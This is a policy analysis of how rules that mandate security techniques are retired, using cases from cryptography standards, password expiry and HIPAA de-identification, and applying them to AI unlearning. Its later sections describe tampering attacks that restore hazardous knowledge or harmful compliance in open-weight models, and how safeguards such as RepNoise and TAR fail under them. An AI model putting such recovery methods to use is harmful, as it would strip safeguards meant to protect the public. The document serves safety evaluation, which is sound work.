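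Validation is also slowing the move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library used in many products, added two of these algorithms in April 2025. OpenSSL's certificate arrived about nineteen months later, in November 2026 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). By December, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records Hurst had collected covered either algorithm. Even after certification, a manufacturer may have to rebuild its product around the new module, and customers without the source code have to wait for the manufacturer to do it.

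Validation makes a deadline binding, but it also delays the products that people need to meet it. An AI rule that required laboratories to certify each safeguard could have the same problem, and a shortage of evaluators would make it worse.

### MUST- and SHOULD+

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no laboratories and no purchasing power, so it relies mostly on telling product makers what to expect.

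Two devices can communicate securely only if they support the same algorithm. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that standards bodies therefore often choose at least one algorithm that every product must support. Such an algorithm is a mandated technique, and IETF standards use the word MUST for this kind of requirement, SHOULD for a strong recommendation and MAY for an option.

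In 2005 the IETF began adding plus and minus signs to the requirement levels in some standards. Products have to support an algorithm marked "MUST-", but the IETF expects to demote it. "SHOULD+" means that the IETF recommends an algorithm and expects to require it later. In the December 2005 list for IKEv2, a protocol that sets up encrypted connections for private networks, Triple DES was MUST- and AES was SHOULD+. In the 2017 replacement, AES was MUST and Triple DES had dropped to MAY, which made it optional.

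A manufacturer reading the 2005 list could see which cipher to design for, even though every product still had to include the older one. A regulator could give notice this way with little effort, before it had enough evidence to deprecate a technique. But the marks have no date, and in this case the change took almost twelve years.

Barker and colleagues recommend introducing a replacement before the old algorithm is close to breaking. The designers of S/MIME, a standard for secure email, added AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010, which gave suppliers six years to adopt it. Barker and colleagues also recommend listing the algorithms in a separate document, so that a standards body can change the list without revising the rest of the protocol.

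### Systems built for replacement

Cryptographic agility means being able to replace an algorithm while a system stays secure and keeps running. Barker and colleagues explain that many early designers didn't plan for this, because they expected an algorithm to last as long as the system that used it. Some devices can only handle RSA keys of one size, for example, so moving to longer keys means buying new devices. (RSA is a widely used method for signatures and for exchanging keys.)

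In an agile protocol, each algorithm or set of algorithms has its own label. When two computers connect, they compare the labels they support and choose one they share. A software maker can add a new algorithm under a new label, and administrators can switch off the old one once enough users have moved. Administrators need a way to know when that has happened. In S/MIME, for instance, email programs can send each other lists of the algorithms they support.

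Agility has risks too. In a downgrade attack, an attacker tampers with the negotiation to trick both computers into choosing the weakest algorithm they share, so protocols need to protect the negotiation. Supporting more algorithms also makes a protocol more complicated and harder to analyse. And if administrators never switch off the old algorithm, the system will still accept the broken one alongside the better one.

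### HAWK: a failure before adoption

An algorithm is easiest to retire before anyone depends on it. The open competitions that produced AES and SHA-3 gave cryptographers a chance to reject algorithms at that stage, and NIST has used a similar process for post-quantum algorithms.

HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signature schemes, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000.

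Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no products to replace and no old signatures at risk. Another post-quantum candidate, SIKE, had also reached a late stage of review before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. Open review worked in both cases, but it depends on someone finding the attack in time. If NIST had standardised HAWK before July 2026, the same discovery would have started a migration.

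### Dual_EC_DRBG: six years of suspicion

Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator, a tool computers use to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers may be able to work out the keys. NIST approved it in 2006 along with three other generators. It came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and had not won an open competition.

The generator used two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it held a secret number, *s*. It multiplied Q by *s* to produce its output, and multiplied P by *s* to get its next secret number. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, showed that whoever chose the points could have built in a back door. Suppose that person had picked them so that P = *d*Q, and kept the number *d*. The attack then works as follows:

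1. The attacker sees one block of output, which is most of the horizontal coordinate of the point *s*Q. The generator leaves out 16 bits, so there are about 65,000 possibilities to try.
2. For each possibility, the attacker multiplies the point by *d*. The correct one gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which reveals the generator's next secret number.
3. The attacker uses that number to predict further output, and checks the prediction against what the generator produces next.

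Outsiders could not tell whether anyone had kept *d*, because computing it from P and Q is believed to be infeasible. Shumow and Ferguson could show that a back door was possible, but not that one existed.

NIST kept its approval of Dual_EC_DRBG in place. The standard let users generate their own points, but validation made matters worse by requiring products seeking FIPS 140 certificates to use the published ones. The security company RSA had also made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in one of its toolkits.

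In September 2013, news organisations reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Within days, NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard that included it for public comment. NIST removed the generator from the final standard in June 2015, and Barker and Roginsky's guidance now lists it as disallowed.

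NIST had approved three other generators in the same publication, so a replacement was available from the start. NIST could also act quickly, as it showed in 2013. But it had no procedure that required it to investigate a serious public suspicion and publish an answer, and it was not independent of the algorithm's sponsor. An outside committee that reviewed NIST's cryptographic work in 2014 concluded that NIST could ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess and reject that advice. A regulator that relies on AI developers to judge their own safeguards could end up in a similar position.

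### Early TLS: a deadline without a count

The payment-card industry sets its own security rules through a council founded by the major card companies. Contracts require merchants and payment processors to follow these rules. In April 2015 the council ruled that SSL, an old protocol for securing web connections, and early versions of its successor TLS were no longer strong enough to protect card data. It banned them in new systems and gave existing systems until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on them.

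The previous October, Google researchers had published POODLE, an attack on the last version of SSL. To keep working with old equipment, many browsers retried with an older protocol when a connection failed. An attacker could therefore cause failures until the browser fell back to SSL, a technique known as a downgrade attack.

In December 2015 the council postponed the deadline by two years, to 30 June 2018. It said the technical change was simple, but discussions with merchants, processors and banks had raised many business problems. Some customers still had old phones and browsers, and a shop that switched off early TLS would lose their orders.

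TLS 1.2 had been available since 2008, so the obstacle was not the lack of a replacement. The council seems to have set its first deadline without knowing how many merchants and customers could meet it. Barker and colleagues recommend including a way to find out when users have moved to a new algorithm, which is the sort of evidence the council needed. The merchants asking for more time would also have to pay for the change, while cardholders bore much of the risk.

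The revised plan was better in one respect, because it required suppliers to act before merchants. Payment processors and other service providers still had to offer a newer version of TLS by June 2016, although merchants had until 2018 to use it. Until they switched, merchants needed a written plan for reducing the risk and migrating. Card terminals that were not vulnerable to the known attacks could keep using the old protocols after 2018.

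### Algorithms that nobody switched off

Weak algorithms can also survive long after everyone agrees that they are weak. Server administrators worry that some customers will no longer be able to connect, so they leave the old algorithm on. Software makers keep supporting it because servers still use it. Barker and colleagues cite RC4, a cipher that web browsers supported until Andrei Popov, a Microsoft engineer, led an effort to end its use. The IETF banned RC4 from TLS in February 2015, and the main browsers dropped it the following year. Barker and colleagues write that "social pressure is often needed" for such a change, and browsers can apply some of that pressure by warning visitors when a site uses a disallowed algorithm.

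Website certificates are particularly hard to change. The organisations that issue them sign them with their own certificates, which may have to last for decades. If a browser stops accepting the algorithm behind an issuer's certificate, every certificate that depends on that one can become invalid.

The Flame spying software, discovered in 2012, exploited a use of the hash function MD5 that Microsoft had overlooked. Researchers had announced MD5 collisions in 2004, but a Microsoft licensing service was still issuing certificates that relied on the function. Flame's makers used a collision to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft, then passed off their software as a genuine Windows update. A stronger hash function had been available for years, and Microsoft had already abandoned MD5 in most of its products, but it lacked a complete inventory of where its systems still used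 MD5.

Federal agencies now have to find and replace many algorithms at once. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, sets out NIST's final plan for moving away from algorithms that a quantum computer could break. The same month, government auditors found that agencies were behind with the work and warned that the delay could let attackers decrypt sensitive data in future (Geller, 2026, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*).

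## What happens when a rule names a technique and has no procedure for retiring it?

Cryptographic retirements often run late, but NIST gives each algorithm a status and publishes the date when that status will change. Many rules that name a technique have no such procedure, and two American cases show what can happen as a result. Other organisations kept requiring regular password changes for years after NIST advised against them. The US health privacy rule still relies on a list of identifying details that officials drew up in 2000, although researchers disagree about how well removing those details protects patients.

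### Why organisations made people change their passwords

Password expiry means forcing users to change their passwords at fixed intervals. The *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (Brand and Makey, 1985) recommended it for US defence computers that held classified or other sensitive information, because a change would lock out anyone who had stolen a password unnoticed. The guideline suggested a maximum password lifetime of one year, or less where there was a known threat.

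Password expiry does little to stop guessing. Suppose a password is eight random letters, which allows about 209 billion combinations, and an attacker can try ten a minute. In a year, the attacker has about a one in 40,000 chance of finding it. If the user changes it every three months, the chance for each password falls to one in 160,000, but there are four passwords to guess, so the chance over the year is almost the same. Expiry helps more when an attacker has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and needs months to work through it, because many will be out of date by then. Organisations often settled on 90 days as a compromise between security and annoyance.

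Brand and Makey also wanted the computer to generate each new password and show it to the user. A thief who knew the old password would then learn nothing about the next one. Many organisations later let people choose their own passwords but still made them expire.

### Guessing the next password

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reports the first large test of whether password expiry locks out someone who already has a user's password. The University of North Carolina made staff and students change their passwords every three months and barred them from reusing one within a year. It gave the researchers about 51,000 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, without the usernames. The researchers cracked around 31,000 and kept the 7,752 accounts where they had cracked at least one password that the user later replaced.

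The researchers then listed 534 small edits a person might make to an old password, such as changing a 1 to a 2, doubling an exclamation mark or swapping two parts. Their program applied up to three edits in a row. It used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which edits to try first, then attacked the remaining fifth.

Starting from an old password, the program found a later one in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds each on average. An attacker can reach that speed only by checking guesses on their own computer. A live login page may lock the account after a few mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most successful edits, used one at a time. These found 17% of the later passwords, with fewer than five guesses on average when they succeeded.

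People who had made such edits before tended to make them again, and the program's success rate among them rose to 63%. Strong passwords weren't a reliable defence either. The program succeeded in 40% of accounts in the fifth with the strongest passwords, compared with 54% in the fifth with the weakest.

The 41% may be too high for users in general, because the sample left out accounts whose passwords Zhang and colleagues could not crack. But they tried only a limited set of edits, and a more thorough attacker would do better. Their program still failed on more than half of the accounts, so expiry had some value, but much less than its supporters assumed. Zhang and colleagues suggested that organisations might drop expiry and ask for much longer passwords instead.

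Their experiment, much like a tampering test of an unlearned model, starts with what an attacker would probably have and measures how much work the attacker still has to do.

### From "should not" to "shall not"

In June 2017 NIST advised organisations not to require periodic password changes, for reasons close to the study's findings. It explained that a forced change gives a false sense of security because attackers can make the same common edits to an old password as users do. It also thought that people are more likely to choose a weak password if they expect to replace it soon.

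Fifteen years after the study, NIST turned this advice into a prohibition. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) write in *Digital Identity Guidelines* that organisations "SHALL NOT" require periodic password changes, where the 2017 version used "SHOULD NOT". Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The guidelines also include a 15-character minimum where the password is the only safeguard, a check against lists of common and leaked passwords, and a limit on failed attempts.

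### Rules that kept the old advice

Businesses that handle card payments answer to the PCI Security Standards Council, which postponed the deadline for early TLS, rather than to NIST. KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 8.2.4*, a page from a firm that assesses compliance, describes the council's rule as it stood in 2017. Users had to change their passwords at least every 90 days, and assessors checked a sample of system settings to confirm this. A company that followed NIST's advice and stopped requiring regular password changes would have failed the assessment.

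PCI SSC's *Can organizations use alternative password management methods* responds that NIST's recommendations form a set, and that a company that drops expiry without adding other protections meets the intent of neither standard. A company could depart from the 90-day rule if it documented how its other controls dealt with the risk. The objection to dropping expiry alone was reasonable, since expiry does stop some attackers. But the documentation requirement left each company to make a case that NIST had already made in general.

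The version of the card standard that contained the flat 90-day rule was in force until 31 March 2024 (Biewener, 2024, *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1. Hello PCI DSS 4.0*), almost seven years after NIST's advice. Under the current version, according to another answer on PCI SSC's website, companies can either require a password change every 90 days or use a system that continually analyses the security of accounts and adjusts access to match. Neither requirement applies where users also need a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

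According to WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard, the new version also states the requirement's purpose, which is to stop a stolen password from remaining usable indefinitely if nobody detects the theft. This is close to a performance test, but the council still lists the 90-day change as an accepted method, and NIST now forbids it. An organisation that wants to follow both the council and NIST has to use one of the alternatives.

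The best figures on how slowly practice follows advice come from Germany. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended regular password changes in 2019 but advised against them from early 2020, except where a company had no way to detect compromised accounts. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of firms before and after the change in advice. In 2019, 72% of respondents said in answer to an open question that their firms used password expiry. By 2023, the figure was 35% on the same question, but 45% when respondents were asked directly about expiry.

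These firms were probably better informed than most, because Gerlitz and colleagues recruited them through the BSI's newsletter. Even so, a quarter of the respondents in 2020 did not know about a change the BSI had made eight months earlier. Many firms that kept expiry in 2023 thought it improved security. Others kept it because someone else required it, with five respondents mentioning official requirements and three mentioning customers. One firm was already dropping expiry but still had to convince its auditor.

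NIST had a similar problem with its readers. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told the agency that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended making passwords expire.

When an organisation copies advice into a contract or an audit checklist, it often leaves out the reasons and any link to the source. If the source is later corrected, each copy stays the same until its owner notices the change and decides to update it. If an AI regulator approved unlearning, government buyers, insurers and cloud providers might well copy the approval into their own terms, and it could stay there after the regulator changed its mind.

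### Eighteen identifiers

The second case is the privacy rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in December 2000 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. The rule restricts how hospitals, insurers and others may share patient records. The restrictions no longer apply once an organisation has "de-identified" the records, and the rule offers two ways to do this.

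Most of the debate concerns the Safe Harbor method, under which the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers, photographs of faces and any other unique number, characteristic or code. It also has to shorten dates to the year and ZIP codes to their first three digits, or drop the ZIP code entirely if 20,000 people or fewer live in the area those digits cover. For example, a woman born on 14 March 1961 who lives in ZIP code 02139 becomes a woman born in 1961 who lives in area 021, and her diagnosis stays in the record.

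Under the method, an organisation may not keep even the last four digits of a Social Security number (Network for Public Health Law, 2020). It must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

### How often can researchers identify patients?

The main danger was already known when HHS wrote the rule. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, obtained hospital records of Massachusetts state employees that gave each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code but no name. She bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and used it to find Governor William Weld's records. Sweeney later estimated that the combination of those three details was unique for 87% of Americans, though Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006.

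The Safe Harbor method works well against this attack. Sweeney's estimate falls to 0.04% when the data include only year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin calculated in 2010 that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's residents would be unique, depending on the state. In 2011, Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky reported an attempt to re-identify patients from about 15,000 hospital records that met the standard. The attackers found 28 apparent matches in commercial data, but only two were correct, or 0.013% of the records.

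An attacker who knows more about a patient is more likely to identify their record. In 2018 Sweeney and three colleagues compared hospital data from Maine and Vermont with local newspaper stories about accidents and illnesses. They then repeated the comparison after removing enough detail from the data to meet the Safe Harbor standard. About 3% of the people named in the Maine stories still matched exactly one hospital record, as did 11% of those in Vermont. The Vermont figure is based on only a few dozen names.

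These results are compatible, because most patients never appear in a newspaper. When one does, the story may describe the injury, which the Safe Harbor method leaves in the record. The risk under the rule therefore seems low for most people and considerably higher for a few. Whether this justifies changing the list depends on how much weight HHS gives to those few people.

### A list that has hardly changed

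The list itself seems to have changed only once, slightly, in 2002. The rule let a hospital attach a code to each record so that it could re-identify the patient later, but the last item on the list appeared to forbid such codes. HHS added an exception to remove the contradiction. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the proposed change. A summary checked in May 2026, *HIPAA De-Identification Standard (45 CFR 164.514(a)-(b))*, still lists 18 categories.

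One item, the 20,000-person limit for ZIP codes, does update automatically. It refers to current census data, so the areas it covers change with the population. HHS could write it this way because the census counts the people in each area. No similar official measure exists for how much an attacker can learn from newspapers and commercial databases.

In 2009 Congress told HHS to issue guidance on de-identification within a year, but HHS didn't issue it until November 2012. In the guidance, HHS says that an organisation doesn't have "actual knowledge", and so doesn't lose its protection, just because it has read studies of re-identification methods. This is fair to hospitals, which can't assume that everyone who receives their data is an expert attacker. But it also means that the method stays approved, however strong the published research against it, unless HHS amends the rule, which sets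 no date for reviewing the list.

HHS may well have been right to leave the list alone, given the low estimates. But without a scheduled review, outsiders cannot easily tell whether HHS has kept the list because the method still works or because amending a regulation takes a lot of effort.

### Expert determination

The rule's other method is closer to a performance test. An expert in statistical methods examines a particular dataset, decides whether the risk of someone identifying a patient is "very small", and documents the analysis. The expert can keep details that the Safe Harbor method would remove, such as exact admission dates, if other changes offset the added risk.

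This method can respond to new research without an amendment. An expert who reads about the newspaper attack can allow for it in the next analysis. The rule does not require a time limit on experts' certificates, but HHS notes in its guidance that some experts set one because technology and the available information change.

Flexibility has drawbacks, however. Compliancy Group's *What is HIPAA 164.514?* points out that the rule gives no number for a "very small" risk, so each expert has to choose a threshold and defend it. Experts may disagree, and they charge for their time, so the list is cheaper and more predictable. An organisation can therefore choose the list for data that an expert might have refused to certify, as long as it doesn't actually know that the data could identify someone.

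### Provisions the drafters could have included

With passwords, NIST corrected its advice but had no way to correct other organisations' rules. A drafter who adopts someone else's technique should name the source and say who must respond when the source changes. The drafter can also refer to the latest version of the standard, though this raises legal problems. The rule should record what the technique is for and what it depends on. If later rules had noted that Brand and Makey's plan relied on machine-generated passwords, someone might have questioned password expiry as soon as people began choosing their own.

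The health data list was in the regulation itself, so HHS could have changed it directly. The drafters should have set a review date and required HHS to publish a reasoned answer to serious new evidence, even if it decided to keep the list. They could also have put a time limit on expert certificates.

An AI rule that offered developers a choice between a named technique and a tampering test could repeat the weakness in HIPAA's two methods. Developers whose models would fail the test could apply the technique instead. A drafter might try to prevent this by withdrawing the safe harbour from any developer that knows its model's hazardous knowledge can be recovered, but developers could then keep the safe harbour by not testing. The rule would have to require the test for all developers, including those that use the approved technique.

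## How do researchers show that a technique hides knowledge instead of removing it?

A rule that requires a tampering test must also specify how to interpret the result. If a model fails a test of hazardous biology after unlearning, evaluators can't tell from its score whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, so they train the model further and repeat the test.

However, if evaluators train the model further on biology papers and its score rises, it may have learned the answers from the papers. Evaluators therefore give the same training to a control, a model that never saw the hazardous material but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the unlearned model improves much faster than the control, unlearning most likely left some of the knowledge in its weights.

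### The recovered share

Some models know more than others to begin with, so raw scores are hard to compare. The recovered share measures how much of the lost accuracy comes back:

recovered share = (accuracy after tampering − accuracy after the safeguard) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after the safeguard)

A share of 0 means that no accuracy came back, and a share of 1 means that all of it did.

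In an invented example, a model answers 70% of the questions correctly at first and 28% after unlearning. Each question has four choices, so guessing would get 25%, and the model appears to have lost the knowledge. Tampering raises its score to 66%, which recovers (66 − 28) ÷ (70 − 28), or about 0.90, of the lost accuracy. A control model trained without the hazardous data also starts at 28%, but the same tampering raises its score only to 36%. That gain is 8 ÷ 42, or about 0.19, of the accuracy the first model lost.

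The control shows that the further training can teach about a fifth of the missing knowledge to a model that never had it. The rest of the unlearned model's recovery came from knowledge it still had. If the control had reached 64% instead, the same 0.90 would mostly show that the material is easy to learn. (How high the share should be before a regulator starts to retire a technique is a separate question.)

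The share of knowledge recovered also depends on how much the evaluators tamper with the model, because almost any model can learn the material with enough training. The share is hard to interpret unless they report how much tampering they did.

The test questions can also give misleading results. Many of these studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions to be related to weapons work but harmless in themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% of the biology questions right. They dropped the questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the answer choices alone.

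A model can also seem to resist tampering because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a test of 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One version had undergone RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text in a random direction. It regained 27 percentage points of accuracy after modest further training. Some other versions regained little, but their general abilities had already collapsed. Evaluators therefore need to check that a resistant model still works.

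### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell whether retraining a model recovers knowledge or teaches it again. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Knowing when one war ended doesn't reveal when the World Health Organization was founded. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If the model got those right, it couldn't have learned them from the retraining.

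Researchers tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They counted only unlearned models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other subjects. After retraining, accuracy on facts learned in the model's original training returned close to its old level. It was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

That 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, so it somewhat overstates the recovery. In the invented example, the unlearned model's 28% accuracy is already 40% of the original 70% before anyone tampers with the model. Even so, Deeb and Roger's results suggest that most of the information was still there.

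The researchers also used birthdays of made-up people, which no model could have known. They retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays on some of them, and it answered at most 31.2% of questions about the others correctly. So the retraining taught the model very little about the facts they held back.

In another experiment, Deeb and Roger hid knowledge on purpose to see whether their test would find it. They taught a model a set of birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then applied unlearning to only the second half, which cut the score to 35% but left the facts in place. Retraining raised the score to 83%, recovering about 0.76 of the lost accuracy. Since all the facts were still there, a recovered share well below 1 doesn't show that a method removed anything.

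The test can therefore prove that knowledge survived, but not that it was removed. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that bringing back some facts would not bring back the others. The test also works poorly for skills like programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the rest.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024; ICLR 2025) reports a related experiment in which researchers retrained unlearned models on a small, unrepresentative part of the forgotten material that left out a particular keyword. The models could then produce the keyword again. Recovery was harder when the models had undergone more unlearning, and more retraining didn't always help.

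### Recovery from harmless data

The cleanest comparison with a control comes from image recognition, where models are small enough to retrain from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort photographs into ten categories, then used several methods to make it unlearn some unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, but rose to nearly 100% after they trained it further on only the other photographs.

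The control was a model trained from scratch without the unusual aeroplanes. It also recognised about half of them, because it had learned from other aeroplanes, but its accuracy stayed at 50% after further training. The recovered share was about 0 for the control, compared with close to 1 for many unlearning methods. The test would have been uninformative with ordinary aeroplane pictures, because a model can recognise a typical aeroplane photograph it has never seen.

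The evidence is mixed on whether training a language model on harmless data restores hidden knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that unlearned models fully recovered the forgotten knowledge after training on a small number of related examples, but not after training on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when they trained models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The outcome seems to depend on the unlearning method and on how close the new text is to the forgotten subject.

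Researchers can sometimes bring knowledge back without any training. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) searched image models for features that represent a forgotten category and adjusted those features while the model was running. With most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested, the model could then recognise much of what it had supposedly forgotten. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to edit a memorised secret out of a model, but the secret came back within one to three training steps. An unedited copy of the model needed two steps to reach the same level of confidence, so the edits had provided no real protection.

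### Perfect behaviour, fast relearning

These results might only mean that current unlearning methods are crude. A better method could make a model behave exactly like one that never saw the material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether that would be enough to remove the knowledge.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and a control model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged only by its answers to questions, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the control learned it.

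They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the control in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the control. The two copies had learned the same behaviour from the same teacher, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean came from their starting weights. They found the same pattern with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

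A developer could release a model that behaves exactly like one that never learned the subject, yet relearns it quickly. This is a strong reason to test open-weight models by changing their weights.

### Safeguards designed to resist tampering

Some developers have tried to make a model's weights resist further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights to resist it. The paper presents TAR as the first method to withstand its tests, which included 28 simulated attackers and up to 5,000 training steps. A similar method, RepNoise, makes the model's internal activity on harmful requests resemble random noise. Its developers reported that a treated model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

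Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the tests on the models the developers had published. The RepNoise tests had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the original settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Without the shuffling, they reproduced the original result, so the developers had reported it correctly, but it didn't hold when the order changed.

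TAR also failed when Qi and colleagues just repeated the original attacks with different random choices. Results also changed when they used different training software, altered the settings slightly or reworded the test prompt. An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so the worst result matters much more than the average.

Other teams had similar results. Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as they got by training the original model in the same way. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR made their image models no more resistant than the first round of unlearning had. Qi and colleagues still think that such methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and that developers could improve them. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand. Some burglary safes already have ratings like this, certifying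 that they will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with common tools.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of checking into a standard set of tests, *TAMPERBENCH*. They applied nine forms of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each combination, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability. They scored how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one form of tampering.

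TamperBench mainly tests refusal. A high score shows that a tampered model will try to answer a harmful request, but not that it can answer correctly. The results are therefore strong evidence against refusal training as a safeguard for open-weight models, and weaker evidence about unlearning.

Hossain and colleagues also note that defences hold up better in their developers' tests than in tests by outsiders. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred steps.

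### How well does data filtering hold up?

Data filtering needs a different measure, namely how much training it takes to teach the model the missing material. Filtering counts as removal almost by definition. If the filter caught everything, the model never saw the material, so comparing it with a control that never saw it either is uninformative.

Filtering may plausibly hold up better than unlearning because it controls what models see during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during this stage.

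In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training on about 305 million tokens of biology text (a token is a word or part of a word). They also passed a test that circuit breaking failed, since further training on Wikipedia text didn't improve their scores on hazardous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot, but they think the harder part may be finding good training text, since the WMDP questions and training material cost over $200,000 to produce. Actually dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

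In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. This may be too low because it is based on the cost of the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran in *Deep Ignorance*, and the filtered models reportedly resisted attacks up to that length. But even a cost several times higher would not stop a determined attacker.

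Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as a chatbot learns patterns in words. They removed all viral proteins from the training data. The largest model, with three billion parameters, became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at other tasks. Training on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80. For models of every size tested, this extra training used less than 0.5% as much data as the original training.

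Most of the missing protein data was public, so there was no shortage like the one O'Brien and colleagues hope for with training text. But the cost of recovery rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They also found that models needed data from a virus family to predict that family's proteins well, so restricting access to such data might help where filtering alone does not.

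#### Information in the prompt

Another limit of filtering is that it removes biological facts but leaves a model able to read and use a biology paper. Making the model more resistant to training can't fix this. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well.

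Circuit breaking made the models worse at using a passage supplied to them, so combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of misuse than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much extra help the model provides. This is less reassuring if the person couldn't understand the passage alone.

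Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic text, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests can arise from almost anything. Even for knowledge, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. It describes filtering as one of the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

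### Possible successors

#### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment suggested that a developer could also use it for safety, by applying ordinary unlearning to a model and then training a new model to imitate it. The new model would pick up the behaviour but not the knowledge hidden in the old weights.

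This worked well on their small models. In some cases the new model relearned the forgotten subject about as slowly as one trained on filtered data. Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. At its strongest, this method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, with 60–80% of the computing, and the developers needed to label only 0.01% of the training data.

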